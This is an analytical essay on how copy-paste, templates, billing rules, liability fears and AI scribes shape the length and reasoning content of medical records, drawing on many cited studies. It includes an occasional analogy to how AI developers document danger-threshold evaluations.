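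The median record was 4,285 words long, so a doctor who sees ten such patients in a day has 42,850 words to review, or about 86 single-spaced pages at 500 words a page. Steinkamp and colleagues suspect that overworked clinicians skip much of this and miss information that is hard to find elsewhere, including the reasons for past decisions. This is plausible, but they counted words and didn't observe clinicians reading the records.

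They also defend the people who copy. The software requires a separate document for every visit and every author, and pasting is the main way to keep something visible that is still true. Telephone notes contain little repetition, but they average only 42 new words each, so a reader has to open about a dozen of them to get 500 new words. Hospital admission notes average 798 new words. If a hospital banned copying and changed nothing else, it might replace repetitive notes with scattered ones. Their counts show this trade-off, but their preferred remedy, redesigned documentation software, calls for some caution because two of the three authors were affiliated with companies.

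The reading load is heaviest in emergency departments, where doctors often meet patients for the first time. *Call me Dr Ishmael* (Patterson, Hekman and colleagues, 2024) counted the notes already on file when patients arrived at emergency departments in a large health system. In 2006 the median was five notes and 1,735 words. In 2022 it was 359 notes and 58,662 words, which is longer than *Fahrenheit 451*.

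This growth came from more notes, including telephone and nursing notes, and not from longer ones. Dividing words by notes gives roughly 350 words a note in 2006 and 160 in 2022. The system's electronic records also began only in 2006, so the early files were bound to be thin. Whatever the cause, a doctor still has about twenty minutes for everything the patient needs.

If repeated text is bloat, readers should lose little when it is removed. Cahoon and colleagues tested this with an AI model as the reader. Their program deleted templated passages and kept only the first copy of anything repeated, which removed 47.3% of the text from the charts of 1,000 randomly chosen patients. They tested the model on the notes of transplant and maternity patients, which the program had shortened by 24% and 31%. The model extracted facts such as a patient's other illnesses about as accurately from the shortened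 notes as from the originals.

So much of the text was unnecessary, at least for looking up facts. Cahoon and colleagues did not test whether a reader could still tell why a doctor had made a decision. The kind of text, as well as its length, also affects an AI reader. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) found that adding AI-written summaries to a record degraded later summaries slightly more than adding the same amount of copied text.

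### Less typing in intensive care

Hospital notes contain a smaller share of typed text than the Oregon clinics' notes. *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes* (Wang, Khanna and Najafi, 2017) examined 23,630 notes by 460 medical students, trainees and hospital doctors. According to the published figures, which Cahoon and colleagues quote, 18% of the text was typed, 46% was copied and 36% was templated.

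*The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) tracks 60,127 daily notes from one medical intensive care unit between 2017 and 2022. The median length of notes by residents (doctors in training) grew from 9,196 characters to 11,092, while the typed share fell from 18% to 9% and the copied share rose from 42% to 56%. Multiplying median length by typed share, as before, shows that typed text fell from roughly 1,655 characters to 998, or from about 275 words to 165.

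The text residents typed shrank by about 40%, so the fall in its share of the note can't be explained only by software adding text around it. Notes by senior doctors, who leave most of the documentation to residents, barely changed. Their median length went from 1,775 to 1,807 characters, and their typed share from 22% to 23%.

Residents typed a smaller share of the text on days when they had more notes to write, which suggests that they were saving time. But Grattan and colleagues could not adjust for how ill the patients were, and the study period includes the Covid pandemic. Character counts also can't show whether prefilled text displaces thinking.

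To check whether the copied text was accurate, a single reviewer took 173 residents' notes from 2022, hid everything except the copied text, and compared it with drug charts, orders, scan reports and specialists' advice. The reviewer found 521 errors in 149 of the notes, an average of about three for every note reviewed. Of the errors, 450 were in the assessment and plan and 71 were in the review of imaging.

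Many of the errors were in the assessment and plan, the section meant to record the doctor's judgment. That is worrying, but it partly reflects what the reviewer could check. The reviewer did not check laboratory results, because templates supplied them, and had nothing to compare the patient's own complaints with. Also, 86 of the errors were in a routine safety checklist within the assessment and plan and had little to do with reasoning.

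Copying may not have caused all 521 errors, either. Most (320) were omissions, such as an antibiotic that was on the drug chart but missing from the plan. A resident typing from scratch might have forgotten it too, and the reviewer did not check any typed text for comparison. The only errors that became more common as the copied share rose were the 58 statements that had been true but no longer were. One note described an improved oxygen reading and a decision to stop dobutamine, a drug that supports the heart, but the reading had since fallen and the patient was back on the drug.

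A later reader would take that sentence for the day's reasoning, though it was left over from an earlier day. It might not have been the same doctor's, because 79 of the 173 notes had an assessment and plan that included text from another author.

Grattan and colleagues work at the same Oregon university where Rule and colleagues studied outpatient notes, so the two studies provide little evidence about habits elsewhere. They also measured different things, since text can be new without anyone having typed it. Even so, they don't both show doctors writing less. The residents' intensive-care notes came to contain fewer of the residents' own words, while the outpatient notes gained new words that became harder to find among the repeated ones.

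## What templates, checkboxes and software drafts do to recorded reasoning

The New York Hospital began keeping permanent case records in the early 1800s, and its staff valued them at first as teaching cases for medical students. *The evolving medical record* (Siegler, 2010) describes free-form accounts of uneven quality that often reflected the physician's personality as well as the medicine of the time. At the end of the century the hospital introduced forms with a fixed structure, which physicians resented, and the narrative part of the record became much shorter.

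Kuhn and colleagues relate that some physicians wrote their doubts in the margins of the forms. According to a summary of Siegler's history in The Rheumatologist, physicians generally conformed to the forms' structure and broke out of it when they had to. A later reader who finds an empty margin therefore can't tell whether the physician had no doubts or didn't think them worth writing down.

Forms may not be the only reason the narrative was lost. The hospital also had physicians start making entries as the case unfolded instead of writing an account afterwards. Someone who writes up a case after the patient has gone home knows how it ended and can tell it as a story. Daily entries would have been choppier even on blank paper, though they are also less prone to hindsight.

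### Normal findings by default

A printed form stayed blank until a physician wrote on it. An electronic template can open with answers such as "lungs clear" and "abdomen soft" already filled in, so the doctor only has to change what is wrong. *Back to Babies*, a study of documentation in a neonatal intensive care unit, used word counts as a rough measure of effort. The counts were hard to interpret because shortcuts that expand into stock text had supplied a baseline of words before the note's author wrote anything.

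Defaults also change what a reader can infer from a true sentence. In the invented case of the woman with the sore calf, the line "No breathlessness" suggests that her doctor considered a blood clot. Suppose half of all doctors would consider one. On a blank page, 80% of those doctors write the line, and so do 10% of the others, perhaps from habit. A reader who finds the line can be 89% confident that the doctor considered a clot (0.40 ÷ 0.45). If a template inserts the line in every note and nobody deletes it, the figure falls to 50%, the same as before the reader opened the note. The numbers are made up, but any default that doctors rarely delete will have this effect.

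Kuhn and colleagues think templates can be valuable when doctors use them appropriately, particularly for the symptom review and the physical examination, where the vocabulary is standard. Observers of emergency physicians later failed to corroborate many entries in those same two parts, though prefilled text may not have been the cause. But standard vocabulary makes text easy to prefill, so the advice favours defaults where a doctor can most easily record a finding without checking it.

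Default text can also end up in the assessment. Kuhn and colleagues include differential diagnoses, the lists of conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms, among the material that some physicians regard as bloat. A template for calf pain could insert "strain, clot, infection, ruptured cyst" every time. A reader would learn what can cause calf pain but not what this doctor thought about this patient.

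### Fields that must contain something

Hospitals make some fields compulsory to prevent omissions. In *Meaningless Use*, Guilherme, Iyeke and colleagues (2023) studied what clinicians enter when they see no use for the answer. New York State had asked emergency departments to record whether each admitted patient had a job and, if so, how they commuted. Hospital systems could decline to take part, but once Long Island Jewish Medical Center's parent company had joined, the software would not let clinicians admit a patient until they had filled in the employment field.

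The researchers compared clinicians' entries for 100 patients admitted in the last three months of 2022 with those of the registration clerks, who ask every patient standard questions about work because payment depends on it. The clinicians had filled in the field for every patient, so a count of completed fields would have shown full compliance, but they had entered "N/A" for 92 patients and "retired" for the other eight. Seven of the eight "retired" entries matched the clerks' records, and the same physician had made all seven.

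Workload didn't seem to explain this, since entries were no more accurate at quiet times of day than at busy ones, though time of day is a crude measure of workload. When asked why they had not entered the information, nearly all the clinicians said it was irrelevant to the visit, and one worried that somebody would use it to discriminate against patients. The design of the field may also have contributed, because choosing "Employed" opened further questions about occupation and commute, while "N/A" took one click.

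The study covered a single department, and the researchers, most of whom worked there, clearly disliked the requirement. A patient's job is also a fact that anyone can look up, so the study provides no direct evidence about recorded reasoning. An analyst who sees "N/A" can at least tell that the answer is missing, although Guilherme and colleagues point out that a careless one might read it as "unemployed".

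False reasons are harder to spot. Guilherme and colleagues cite a study of why intensive-care clinicians overrode drug warnings. About a quarter of the time, the clinicians chose "inaccurate warning" as their reason when the warning was accurate. An auditor who saw only those entries would conclude that the warning system was faulty and might never ask about the clinicians' judgment.

Kuhn and colleagues propose two rules that would remove some of these fields. Hospitals should collect structured data only where it helps care or is essential for assessing and reporting quality, and software should not make anyone tick a box to confirm something the record already shows. Guilherme and colleagues suggest that the New York hospital instead send the state the answers about employment it already had from its clerks.

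### Categories too coarse for a doubt

The doctor who examined the sore calf thought a clot was less likely than a strain, but that missing one could be fatal. Suppose a template replaced the written assessment with a choice between "clot suspected" and "clot not suspected". The doctor could defend either answer, but a colleague reading it would not learn why a patient with probable muscle strain was having a blood test. A scale from 0 to 10 would record how likely the doctor thought a clot was, but not the danger of missing one.

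In *Effectiveness and perceptions of using templates in long-term condition reviews*, Morrissey, Shepherd and colleagues (2021) collected studies of the templates that clinics use for check-ups on conditions such as asthma and diabetes. Some health professionals felt that tick boxes forced them to sort patients into categories and overrode nuances. They also disliked templates with no space for comments. Some added their own comment boxes, and others wrote notes by hand and completed the template after the patient had left.

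Such workarounds can lengthen the record. Emergency clinicians interviewed for *Understanding the perceived role of electronic health records and workflow fragmentation* said that checkboxes gave an inadequate picture of the patient, so they typed extra text for context. They found the duplication tiresome.

More detailed categories only partly solve the problem. For *Exploring Physicians’ Dual Perspectives on the Transition From Free Text* (2025), Golburean, Pedersen and colleagues observed and interviewed 14 physicians in a Norwegian surgical department about a year after it adopted software designed for structured entries. The new coding vocabulary was much more detailed than the old diagnostic codes. Some physicians thought it captured more nuance, while others just found it more complex. Most still preferred free text and, knowing their colleagues did too, distrusted some of the coded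 data. Templates for routine procedures were more popular because they saved time and covered everything the physicians had to record.

AI developers face a similar problem when they have to say whether a model has reached a danger threshold. If a table listed only "reached", readers couldn't tell whether the tests were clearly positive or the company couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold, as has happened at OpenAI.

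### Assembling a note instead of thinking it through

Doctors do some of their thinking while they write. *Cooperative epistemic work in medical practice* describes clinical notes as a "tool for thinking" that helps a physician make sense of a patient's history and current condition, and as a way to coordinate with colleagues. Doctors who let software draft their notes might therefore lose a chance to think through the case.

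For *Clinical documentation* (Mamykina, Vawdrey and colleagues, 2012), an observer shadowed 11 residents on a general medicine unit in New York for close to 100 hours in 2010 and logged 96 note-writing sessions. The residents switched between activities more than ten times per note on average. They looked elsewhere in the electronic health record nearly four times per note and at their paper memos about once, and sometimes they rang or spoke to a colleague. Seven of the ten most common switches involved an activity other than entering text.

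Mamykina and colleagues conclude that writing a note is synthesis, in which a doctor gathers scattered information and interprets it. Writing could also prompt action, as when a resident listing a patient's drugs might remember a decision to change a dose and update the order at once. Doctors who wrote their notes early in the day said it helped them pull the case together before presenting it to colleagues on rounds.

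The software's designers had apparently assumed that an author already knows what to say and only needs a quick way to enter it. The note opened in one part of the program and the patient's results in another, so some residents kept two windows open, and others printed the results or copied them out by hand. A few used autofill to pull much of the available data into the note, just to see it while they wrote the assessment and plan.

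Residents with that last habit imported the results because they were thinking about them, so imported text doesn't always replace thought. But the later reader gets a page of numbers with no sign of which ones mattered. Another resident could import the same results, carry forward yesterday's assessment and sign, and the note may look much the same.

We can't tell from the study how often that happens. The observer counted switches between activities, but a resident also switches when looking for a misplaced potassium result. Nobody judged the finished notes or compared them with notes written on paper, and the residents all worked in one unit with one system.

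Colicchio and Cimino (2019), in *Clinicians’ reasoning as reflected in electronic clinical note-entry and reading/retrieval*, searched the literature up to April 2018 and found 23 relevant studies, only three of which examined how clinicians decide what to put in a note. The six on note entry showed that software design affects what clinicians write, and the 12 on reading found that clinicians read the assessment and plan more than any other section.

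### What templates do well

Templates can improve the doctor's decision as well as the record. A tired doctor at three in the morning may forget to ask a woman with a sore calf whether she takes a contraceptive pill, and a blank line for it on the template could be the only thing that prompts the question.

*Strategies for improving physician documentation in the emergency department* (Lorenzetti, Quan and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 19 studies of attempts to improve emergency notes. The table compares results for five templates from these studies with those for the department's usual notes.

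| Template | Effect on completeness | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Admission of children, UK | 24 of 25 core details, against 17.6 | 144 words per note, against 184 |
| Brain and nerve injuries, Canada | More notes gave the time of the incident, the transfer and the medical history | Fewer notes gave the treatment plan |
| Psychiatric assessment, Australia | Median score of 33 out of 100, against 18 | None reported |
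| General emergency chart, New Zealand | 8 of 8 items, against 7 | None reported |
| All emergency patients, US (randomised trial) | Not measured | Average bill of $137, against $108; no significant change in treatment time |

The British result counts most against critics of templates, because the notes became more complete and about a fifth shorter. Telling doctors what to record may not work as well as giving them a template. In an Australian children's emergency department, teaching and reminders did not significantly change asthma notes, while a compulsory form improved 8 of the 19 items researchers checked.

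Morrissey and colleagues found that templates for long-term conditions significantly improved the recording of key measures in 11 of 14 studies. In one, the share of asthma patients with a documented action plan rose from 10% to 74%, though another study found no significant change. One nurse valued templates as reminders "to make sure you don't miss anything", while another said that with a template "you don't really have to think a lot for yourself".

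Most of these studies measured completeness, and several counted the items printed on the template. A form with eight headings will do well on a test of whether notes cover those headings. Only one of the 14 studies of long-term conditions measured patients' health, and it found no effect. Morrissey and colleagues had some concerns about bias in all four randomised trials and rated the risk as moderate to serious in the rest. Neither review reports testing whether a later reader could work out why a doctor had made a decision.

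The Canadian template in the table suggests that better prompts for some items can lead doctors to leave out others. Doctors who used it recorded background facts better but wrote down the treatment plan less often. Something similar happened in another Canadian study, where a hospital trained its doctors to record details of injuries, put reminder labels on charts and added space for the answers. The charts contained more of the requested details overall, but only 12.1% recorded prevention measures, against 21.4% in the comparison group. These are two results out of 19 studies, so they show that prompts can have this effect, not that they usually do. Perhaps the doctors stopped writing once they had filled in the last printed box.

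Most of the emergency templates were also preprinted forms with blanks to fill in. The evidence for them supports prompting doctors for an answer, but has little bearing on software that supplies the answer in advance.

### Notes drafted by AI scribes

AI scribes are meant to eliminate both checkboxes and stock phrases. Each draft is based on what people said at that visit, so it should be more specific than a template, and the clinician can correct it before signing.

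*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which 238 physicians in 14 specialties either used one of two commercial scribes or worked as usual for two months. Those with a scribe used it in only about a third of their visits. Nabla reduced time spent in notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, while Microsoft's product made no significant difference. Physicians said they saw clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", with average ratings of 2.7 and 2.8 on a five-point scale. These ratings cover only the mistakes physicians noticed, and omissions are easier to overlook than incorrect statements.

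Omissions also make the length of these notes hard to interpret. Scribes have shortened notes in some studies, including one in emergency care, but *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cautions that a shorter note could be more efficient or could lack something relevant. In a study of 710 emergency visits described in that review, physicians added significantly more text with an AI scribe than with a human one. The AI-scribe notes were of comparable quality for adults but lower quality for children.

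Comparisons of notes by AI scribes and clinicians have had conflicting results. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes the one least favourable to the software. Researchers from the Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five simulated visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters, who didn't know which notes were which, scored the human notes higher in every case. The gap was widest in a case of acute back pain, where the clinicians averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the software 20.3, according to The Hospitalist. NEJM Clinician reports that some of the recordings were deliberately difficult, with accented speech in two, background noise in one and masked speakers in one.

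An outpatient trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, compared 18 pairs of notes on the same appointments, and the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 37.1 out of 40 against 34.6. They were more thorough and better organised but slightly less accurate. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* found physicians' notes modestly better overall than the AI's. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* rated notes from six products in Canada as good to excellent but found persistent omissions.

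The disagreement probably comes partly from what the AI notes are compared with. Clinicians who write up a recording for a study may take more care than those with a full waiting room. In ordinary practice, Weiner and colleagues found that 18% of human-written notes lacked follow-up plans, so omissions are not unique to AI. The products are also changing quickly, and error rates from late 2024 may already be out of date.

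These scores are all weak evidence of whether a note gives the reasons behind a decision. The clinicians in the Veterans study wrote from recordings of simulated visits, so they, like the software, had to infer the reasoning from the conversation.

### Reasons that nobody says aloud

A more accurate scribe would still miss what the clinician thinks but doesn't say. In *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026) studied a 2025 pilot in general practices and hospital clinics in the English Midlands. They interviewed 45 people, including clinicians, secretaries, managers and vendors, and observed 16 hours of consultations. Some participants said the system struggled to capture the clinical reasoning behind their questions. For example, if a doctor asks about breathlessness because she suspects a clot, the recording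 contains only the question and the answer.

Clinicians sometimes have good reasons to keep quiet. *Unintended Consequences of Nationwide Electronic Health Record Adoption* notes that they may deliberately choose what to tell the patient and what to put in the record, and warns that this could compromise speech-based tools. The doctor with the sore-calf patient might well write that a missed clot can kill, but would probably use gentler words with her.

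In the English pilot, several clinicians adapted to the scribe by explaining their thinking aloud. One GP spoke "as if there was a ghost in the room" and felt more robotic, while others thought the habit made consultations clearer. It could also improve records, since hindsight can't influence a reason spoken during the visit. But clinicians who know the software is transcribing them may choose their words with a lawsuit in mind, and some participants valued the scribe because it captured detail that might protect them later.

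These are the impressions of a small group of confident technology users during a short pilot. Many had tried two products, and the main one was so immature that none of them supported a full roll-out. Cresswell and colleagues didn't check the notes against recordings, so nobody knows how much reasoning the drafts left out or how much of it the clinicians restored when editing.

The interviews also suggest that clinicians can miss a chance to think through a case when they don't compose the text. A hospital doctor described dictating a letter as remembering the case, thinking about the facts and distilling them into a narrative. With a scribe, the doctor starts with a finished narrative and has to decide whether to agree with it. If the draft contains a sensible paragraph about the risk of a clot, a busy doctor may sign it without weighing that risk.

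A few clinicians found that the software drafts didn't remind them of the consultation the way their own notes did. One GP said that reading about a patient's last visit now took five minutes, compared with 20 seconds for the GP's own brief notes.

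## Defensive documentation, and how much of it liability explains

Software lets a doctor add forty lines to a note with one keystroke, but it doesn't explain why the doctor wants them there. Many doctors would say they are afraid of being sued. If that is the main reason, AI developers should expect similar trouble with their own records, since they face lawsuits too. But American doctors also had to write long notes to get paid, and AI companies aren't paid by the number of items in their safety reports. How well the comparison holds therefore depends partly on how much of the extra text comes from fear of lawsuits and how much from the payment rules.

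### Writing to protect the author

Defensive documentation affects a doctor's notes, while defensive medicine affects the care itself, as when a doctor orders a scan the patient doesn't need or avoids patients who seem likely to sue. CRICO, the malpractice insurer of Harvard's medical community, places both on one spectrum. It begins with notes that communicate reasoning, moves on to notes that add volume but not understanding, and can end in changed care.

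Defensive medicine and defensive documentation can each occur without the other. Suppose the doctor in the invented case of the woman with the sore calf orders an ultrasound only because a lawyer might one day ask about it. That is defensive medicine, even if the note says only "ultrasound to look for clot". Another doctor might order nothing unnecessary but list thirty normal findings in the note.

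Prudent recording is harder to separate from defensive documentation, because the words can be identical. A doctor who writes that she told the woman to come back at once if the leg swelled protects herself and also tells the next doctor what the patient knows. CRICO separates the two by the author's aim, which is either to help the next clinician understand the reasoning or to find the most protective wording. It considers the second aim improper only if it takes over. This distinction is sensible for someone writing a note, but a reader can't use it because the author's motive isn't on the page. A reader can at most ask whether a colleague would miss the passage if it were removed.

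Defensive documentation takes three main forms. The entries in this table are invented and concern the same woman.

| Form | Entry | What happens to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Recording too much | "No fever, chills, rash, headache, ear pain, sore throat, cough, breathlessness, nausea, joint pain or low mood." | The one answer that bears on a clot is eighth in a list of eleven |
| Hedging | "Findings may represent strain. Clot cannot be entirely excluded." | The reader can't tell whether the doctor was worried |
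| Leaving things out | "Blood test today." (The doctor had considered an immediate scan, and a colleague had argued for one.) | The rejected option and the disagreement are gone |

The hedged entry is literally true, since nobody can entirely rule out a clot by looking at a leg. But the doctor in the original example had a definite view of which was more likely, and the entry omits that view.

Omissions are the hardest of the three to study because they leave no text to count. Some omissions follow good advice. A podcast from CRICO tells clinicians not to judge patients or point fingers in the record, and *Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice* (2022), a review of lawsuits in which documentation was an issue, also warns against judgmental language. Patients who read their notes will be grateful for this, but a nervous doctor could easily take a ban on finger-pointing as a reason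 to leave out any disagreement with a colleague, which a faithful record would include.

### What clinicians say they do

When asked how lawsuits and complaints have changed their work, clinicians most often say that they write more. *Defensive healthcare practice* (Lorenc, Khouja and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 17 qualitative studies of doctors, midwives and nurses. Ten of the studies were about obstetrics or midwifery. Seven were from the United Kingdom, and only one, of 15 obstetricians, was from the United States.

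Clinicians were much vaguer about defensive treatment than about defensive paperwork. Many agreed that defensive medicine was everywhere, but apart from caesarean sections, few could name a treatment that they thought doctors often gave for defensive reasons. In two of the studies, participants offered few specific examples or offered ones that became arguable on closer discussion. A participant in a study of New Zealand midwives said of paperwork, "You write screeds and screeds to cover yourself."

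It is less clear what they were protecting themselves against. New Zealand has a no-fault compensation scheme that has largely replaced lawsuits over medical injuries, so a midwife there who talks about litigation may be thinking of complaints and disciplinary hearings. Obstetricians in a Swiss study seldom linked their fear of malpractice claims to a specific event. Patients had complained about every general practitioner in a Danish study, but this did not seem to have changed their practice much, perhaps because the doctors thought most of the complaints ridiculous.

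The Danish doctors did describe one habit, entering long lists of negative findings, as defensive. They also complained of "limitless, meaningless documentation", which they blamed on a government policy of appraising quality. Lorenc and colleagues found the same mixture of causes elsewhere. Clinicians used the word "defensive" for text they wrote because of lawsuits, targets, guidelines or inspections, and sometimes out of plain caution. Some were afraid of missing something terrible, whether or not anybody complained.

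Fear of litigation also had more effect on clinicians who felt that their peers and institutions would not support them, and they dreaded complaints that colleagues considered justified more than those that colleagues thought frivolous. Part of what doctors call fear of the law may therefore be fear of losing their standing at work, which a change in malpractice law would do little to relieve.

Lorenc and colleagues think it is arguably impossible to measure objectively how much each of these motives contributes. They may be too pessimistic about documentation, since researchers can at least count words before and after a rule changes. But they are right about interviews. A clinician who says that lawsuits made her notes longer is giving a theory about her own behaviour, and the review doesn't compare such theories with the notes.

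Surveys have a similar problem. *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices* (Yılmaz Başer, Başer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 128 emergency specialists in Türkiye. More than four-fifths said malpractice concerns influenced how they documented care. Only 21 (16.4%) had faced a malpractice lawsuit, though 100 (78.1%) had a colleague who had faced one.

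The more anxious specialists also reported more defensive behaviour of the kind meant to provide reassurance, with a correlation of 0.38, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The score for this behaviour combined nine questions, which covered extra tests, consultations and unnecessary admissions as well as documentation, so the correlation might have nothing to do with notes.

Specialists who had been through a lawsuit were less likely than the others to say they had reconsidered a medical decision because of malpractice (57% against 80%), which fits the idea of a diffuse fear fairly well. But only 21 specialists had been through a lawsuit, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The survey was also distributed through open links on professional networks, so the response rate is unknown, and anxious doctors were presumably more inclined to answer. The questions also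 named malpractice as the cause, and Lorenc and colleagues point out that the reported rate of defensive medicine can change considerably with the wording of the question.

Neither source covers hedging in much detail. The best evidence on it is *Sonographers' perspectives towards the increase in medico-legal litigation* (Watkin-Bennett and White, 2026), an interview study of only six sonographers in the UK's National Health Service, who perform ultrasound scans and write up the results for other clinicians. The study excluded anyone an employer or regulator had ever investigated. All six said fear of litigation affected their work, and many felt they had to use ambiguous language in their reports. One with nine years' experience said, "If medical legal wasn't an issue, I would be more decisive."

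A vague scan report seems more worrying than a long list of normal findings. A reader can skip the list, but a doctor who receives a vague report has to decide whether the scan was unclear or the sonographer was being careful. If the sonographer was being careful, they withheld an opinion that would have helped. The doctor might then order another scan, so that one person's defensive documentation leads to extra care from another. Participants in Watkin-Bennett and White's study thought litigation concerns contributed to unnecessary follow-up imaging.

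These interviews can't show how common this is, because the participants were six volunteers who answered an advertisement on the researcher's own social media accounts. The interviewer was an experienced sonographer who may have shared their worries. Nobody compared the participants' reports with those of less fearful colleagues. Ultrasound also has limits, as one participant noted, so some of the cautious wording was probably accurate rather than defensive.

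### What insurers want doctors to write

Fear of lawsuits may make notes longer and vaguer, but malpractice insurers advise against writing them that way. In the podcast from the insurer CRICO, Jonathan Einbinder, an internist who works for the company, says that a doctor can make a wrong decision and still have a much more defensible case if the note records the reasoning behind it, including the other diagnoses considered. Kuhn and colleagues likewise list clear statements of reasoning among the things courts have encouraged.

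*Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice* goes further and advises emergency physicians to rely less on forms and templates. It found that generic records, like inaccurate or incomplete ones, weaken a doctor's defence and make a patient's lawyer more likely to take the case. On this view, a doctor who wanted only to win in court would write a note fairly close to the one a colleague wants to read.

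Candello, CRICO's data division, has tried to estimate the cost of bad documentation using claims from insurers across the country. Among cases that closed without payment to the patient, those with documentation failures cost an average of $67,000 to defend, compared with $44,000 for the rest, and took longer to resolve. Among cases that ended in a payment, documentation problems made no significant difference to the time or cost of the defence. CRICO suggests that clinical judgment, the severity of the injury and the question of what caused it matter more in those cases.

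That doesn't mean documentation is irrelevant once a patient has a good claim. According to the podcast, documentation failures appeared in about one in five cases, and the odds of a payment were 140% higher when they did. The payments were also about 54% larger. Odds are easy to misread, so suppose that 30 of every 100 cases without a documentation failure end in a payment. Odds 140% higher would make it about 51 of every 100 cases with one. (The 30 is only an illustration.)

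These figures are correlations and could mislead. A rushed or careless doctor may both examine patients badly and write bad notes, in which case better notes would not have changed the outcome of the case. Reviewers probably read the record more closely when the injury is serious, and so find more faults. The comparison of defence costs covers only cases that ended without payment, so it leaves out any case that was settled because of a bad note but would otherwise have been won.

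The category is also broad. It includes inconsistent notes, missing consent forms and unclear reasons, so the $23,000 difference doesn't measure the cost of leaving out a reason. The case series includes only lawsuits in which documentation was already an issue, and it doesn't count the doctors who wrote generic notes and were never sued.

Still, the insurers' advice creates a puzzle. If stated reasons protect doctors, why would frightened doctors write lists of normal findings?

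Perhaps clinicians have learned a different lesson. CRICO says they hear early in their training that if something isn't in the record, it didn't happen. Taken literally, that means writing everything down, whether it is the reason for a decision or the fact that an eardrum looked normal. *Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice* adds that physicians get very little teaching or feedback on their documentation, so most of them may never hear the more sophisticated version of this advice.

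The doctor also has to write before anyone knows what will go wrong. A lawyer can later pick out the one question the doctor didn't ask. Adding a line takes the doctor only a click, though it takes up other readers' time, so adding it is reasonable even if a judge would have preferred a good paragraph of reasoning. Liability could therefore lengthen notes because of what doctors believe courts reward, whether or not they are right.

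The insurers' advice is also a problem for anyone who wants faithful records, because a defence lawyer needs reasons that look sound, whether or not they led to the decision. CRICO recommends writing notes at the time and putting later changes in a clearly marked addendum, but that only guards against hindsight.

### Getting paid by the documented item

Payment is the main rival to liability as an explanation for long American notes. Kuhn and colleagues accept that defensive medicine lengthened notes, but say that the payment rules of 1995 and 1997 "dwarfed" its effect.

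Before those rules, doctors chose the billing level for an office visit according to how long it took or how difficult it seemed. They could make the note as long or as short as they liked, however complicated the visit. The new rules tied each level of payment to what the note contained, including the number of items recorded under the physical examination, which doctors called "bullets".

The doctor who sees the patient with the sore calf asks only about chest pain and breathlessness, and she writes down two answers. If the payment level she thinks the visit deserves requires a review of ten body systems, her note falls short, however well she has thought about the case. She can meet the requirement by adding seven words, "ten point review of systems was negative." Kuhn and colleagues call such phrases clinically meaningless and say that physicians introduced them to satisfy the rules.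 For many doctors, care became a two-step process of treating the patient and then "backfilling" the note.

Electronic records made backfilling easy. A doctor using paper had to remember which normal findings to add, but software could supply them all. According to Kuhn and colleagues, this was the original business case for the software, because it was supposed to get doctors the right billing code and keep them out of trouble with auditors.

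The penalties help explain why payment might have mattered more than lawsuits. Malpractice suits were rare, but the billing rules applied to every visit, and a doctor who broke them could face fines, exclusion from Medicare and Medicaid, or even criminal charges. This effort didn't make the bills accurate. Federal inspectors reported in 2014 that 26% of Medicare claims for these visits were coded too high and 14.5% too low, with no significant difference between doctors who used paper and those who used software.

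Kuhn and colleagues offer no measurement to support "dwarfed", and they wrote for a physicians' organisation whose members disliked the rules. But their account fits what Berdahl and colleagues observed in emergency departments, where physicians documented far more body systems than the recordings supported. A payment rule that rewards such entries explains this better than fear of a lawsuit, since a false entry could embarrass a doctor in court. Those visits fell under the old rules, which applied in emergency medicine until January 2023, according to *Evaluating Billing Code Distributions in the Emergency Department*.

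### What happened when the counting stopped

The billing rules for office visits changed earlier, in January 2021. Medicare and the American Medical Association had revised them together so that doctors no longer had to document set amounts of history, examination and symptom review to justify a code. The level of payment now depended on the complexity of the medical decision or on the total time the doctor spent.

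The billing reform is a useful natural experiment because it changed one suspected cause of long notes, the payment rules, without changing another, malpractice law. If the old payment rules were what kept notes long, notes should have become shorter after the reform.

Apathy (2022), in *Impact of E/M Guidelines on Billing & Notes*, looked at software-use records from nearly every American outpatient clinician on Epic's system. Kleinschmidt and Twedt (2022), in *Impact of a Standardized Note Template on Note Length*, followed primary care clinicians at UW Health in Wisconsin. Maisel, Thombley and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Electronic Health Record Use After Changes*, measured the time spent writing notes, but not note length, at clinics using Cerner, a rival system. The table shows their results alongside the longer series from Bartelt and colleagues.

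| Source | Clinicians | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apathy | 303,547 | September 2020 to April 2021 | None in average note length or time |
| Kleinschmidt and Twedt | 212 | August 2020 to June 2021 | 56 characters shorter, from 3,614 (could be chance) |
| Maisel and colleagues | 18,392 | Late 2020 to late 2021 | 7 to 16 seconds less writing per visit, depending on specialty |
| Bartelt and colleagues | 166,318 | May 2020 to April 2023 | Notes 8.1% longer |

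The clinics had noticed the reform, since they changed their billing almost at once, even though they didn't change their notes. Apathy found that the share of visits billed at the highest level rose by more than a fifth within months. Dermatologists went from billing 22% of their visits at the second-highest level to 34%, according to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute.

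Medicare had estimated that the reform would save only 19 seconds per visit, Maisel and colleagues report, and the Cerner clinics saved slightly less than that. Writing time there had also been falling slightly before the reform.

The payment reform could have failed to shorten notes for reasons other than liability, and some of those reasons have better evidence. Apathy does list the note's role as a legal document among the matters still to address, but the reform's failure alone doesn't show that liability kept notes long.

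The old rules had shaped the templates, which remained in place when the rules changed on January 1. Among physicians who did shorten their notes, Apathy attributes between 55% and 64% of the net reduction to shorter templates and other automatic text. For physicians who wrote long notes, less copying accounted for another 27%. Most of the text that disappeared was therefore text the doctors hadn't typed. A template that still inserts ten normal findings because of a 1997 rule will keep doing so until somebody edits it.

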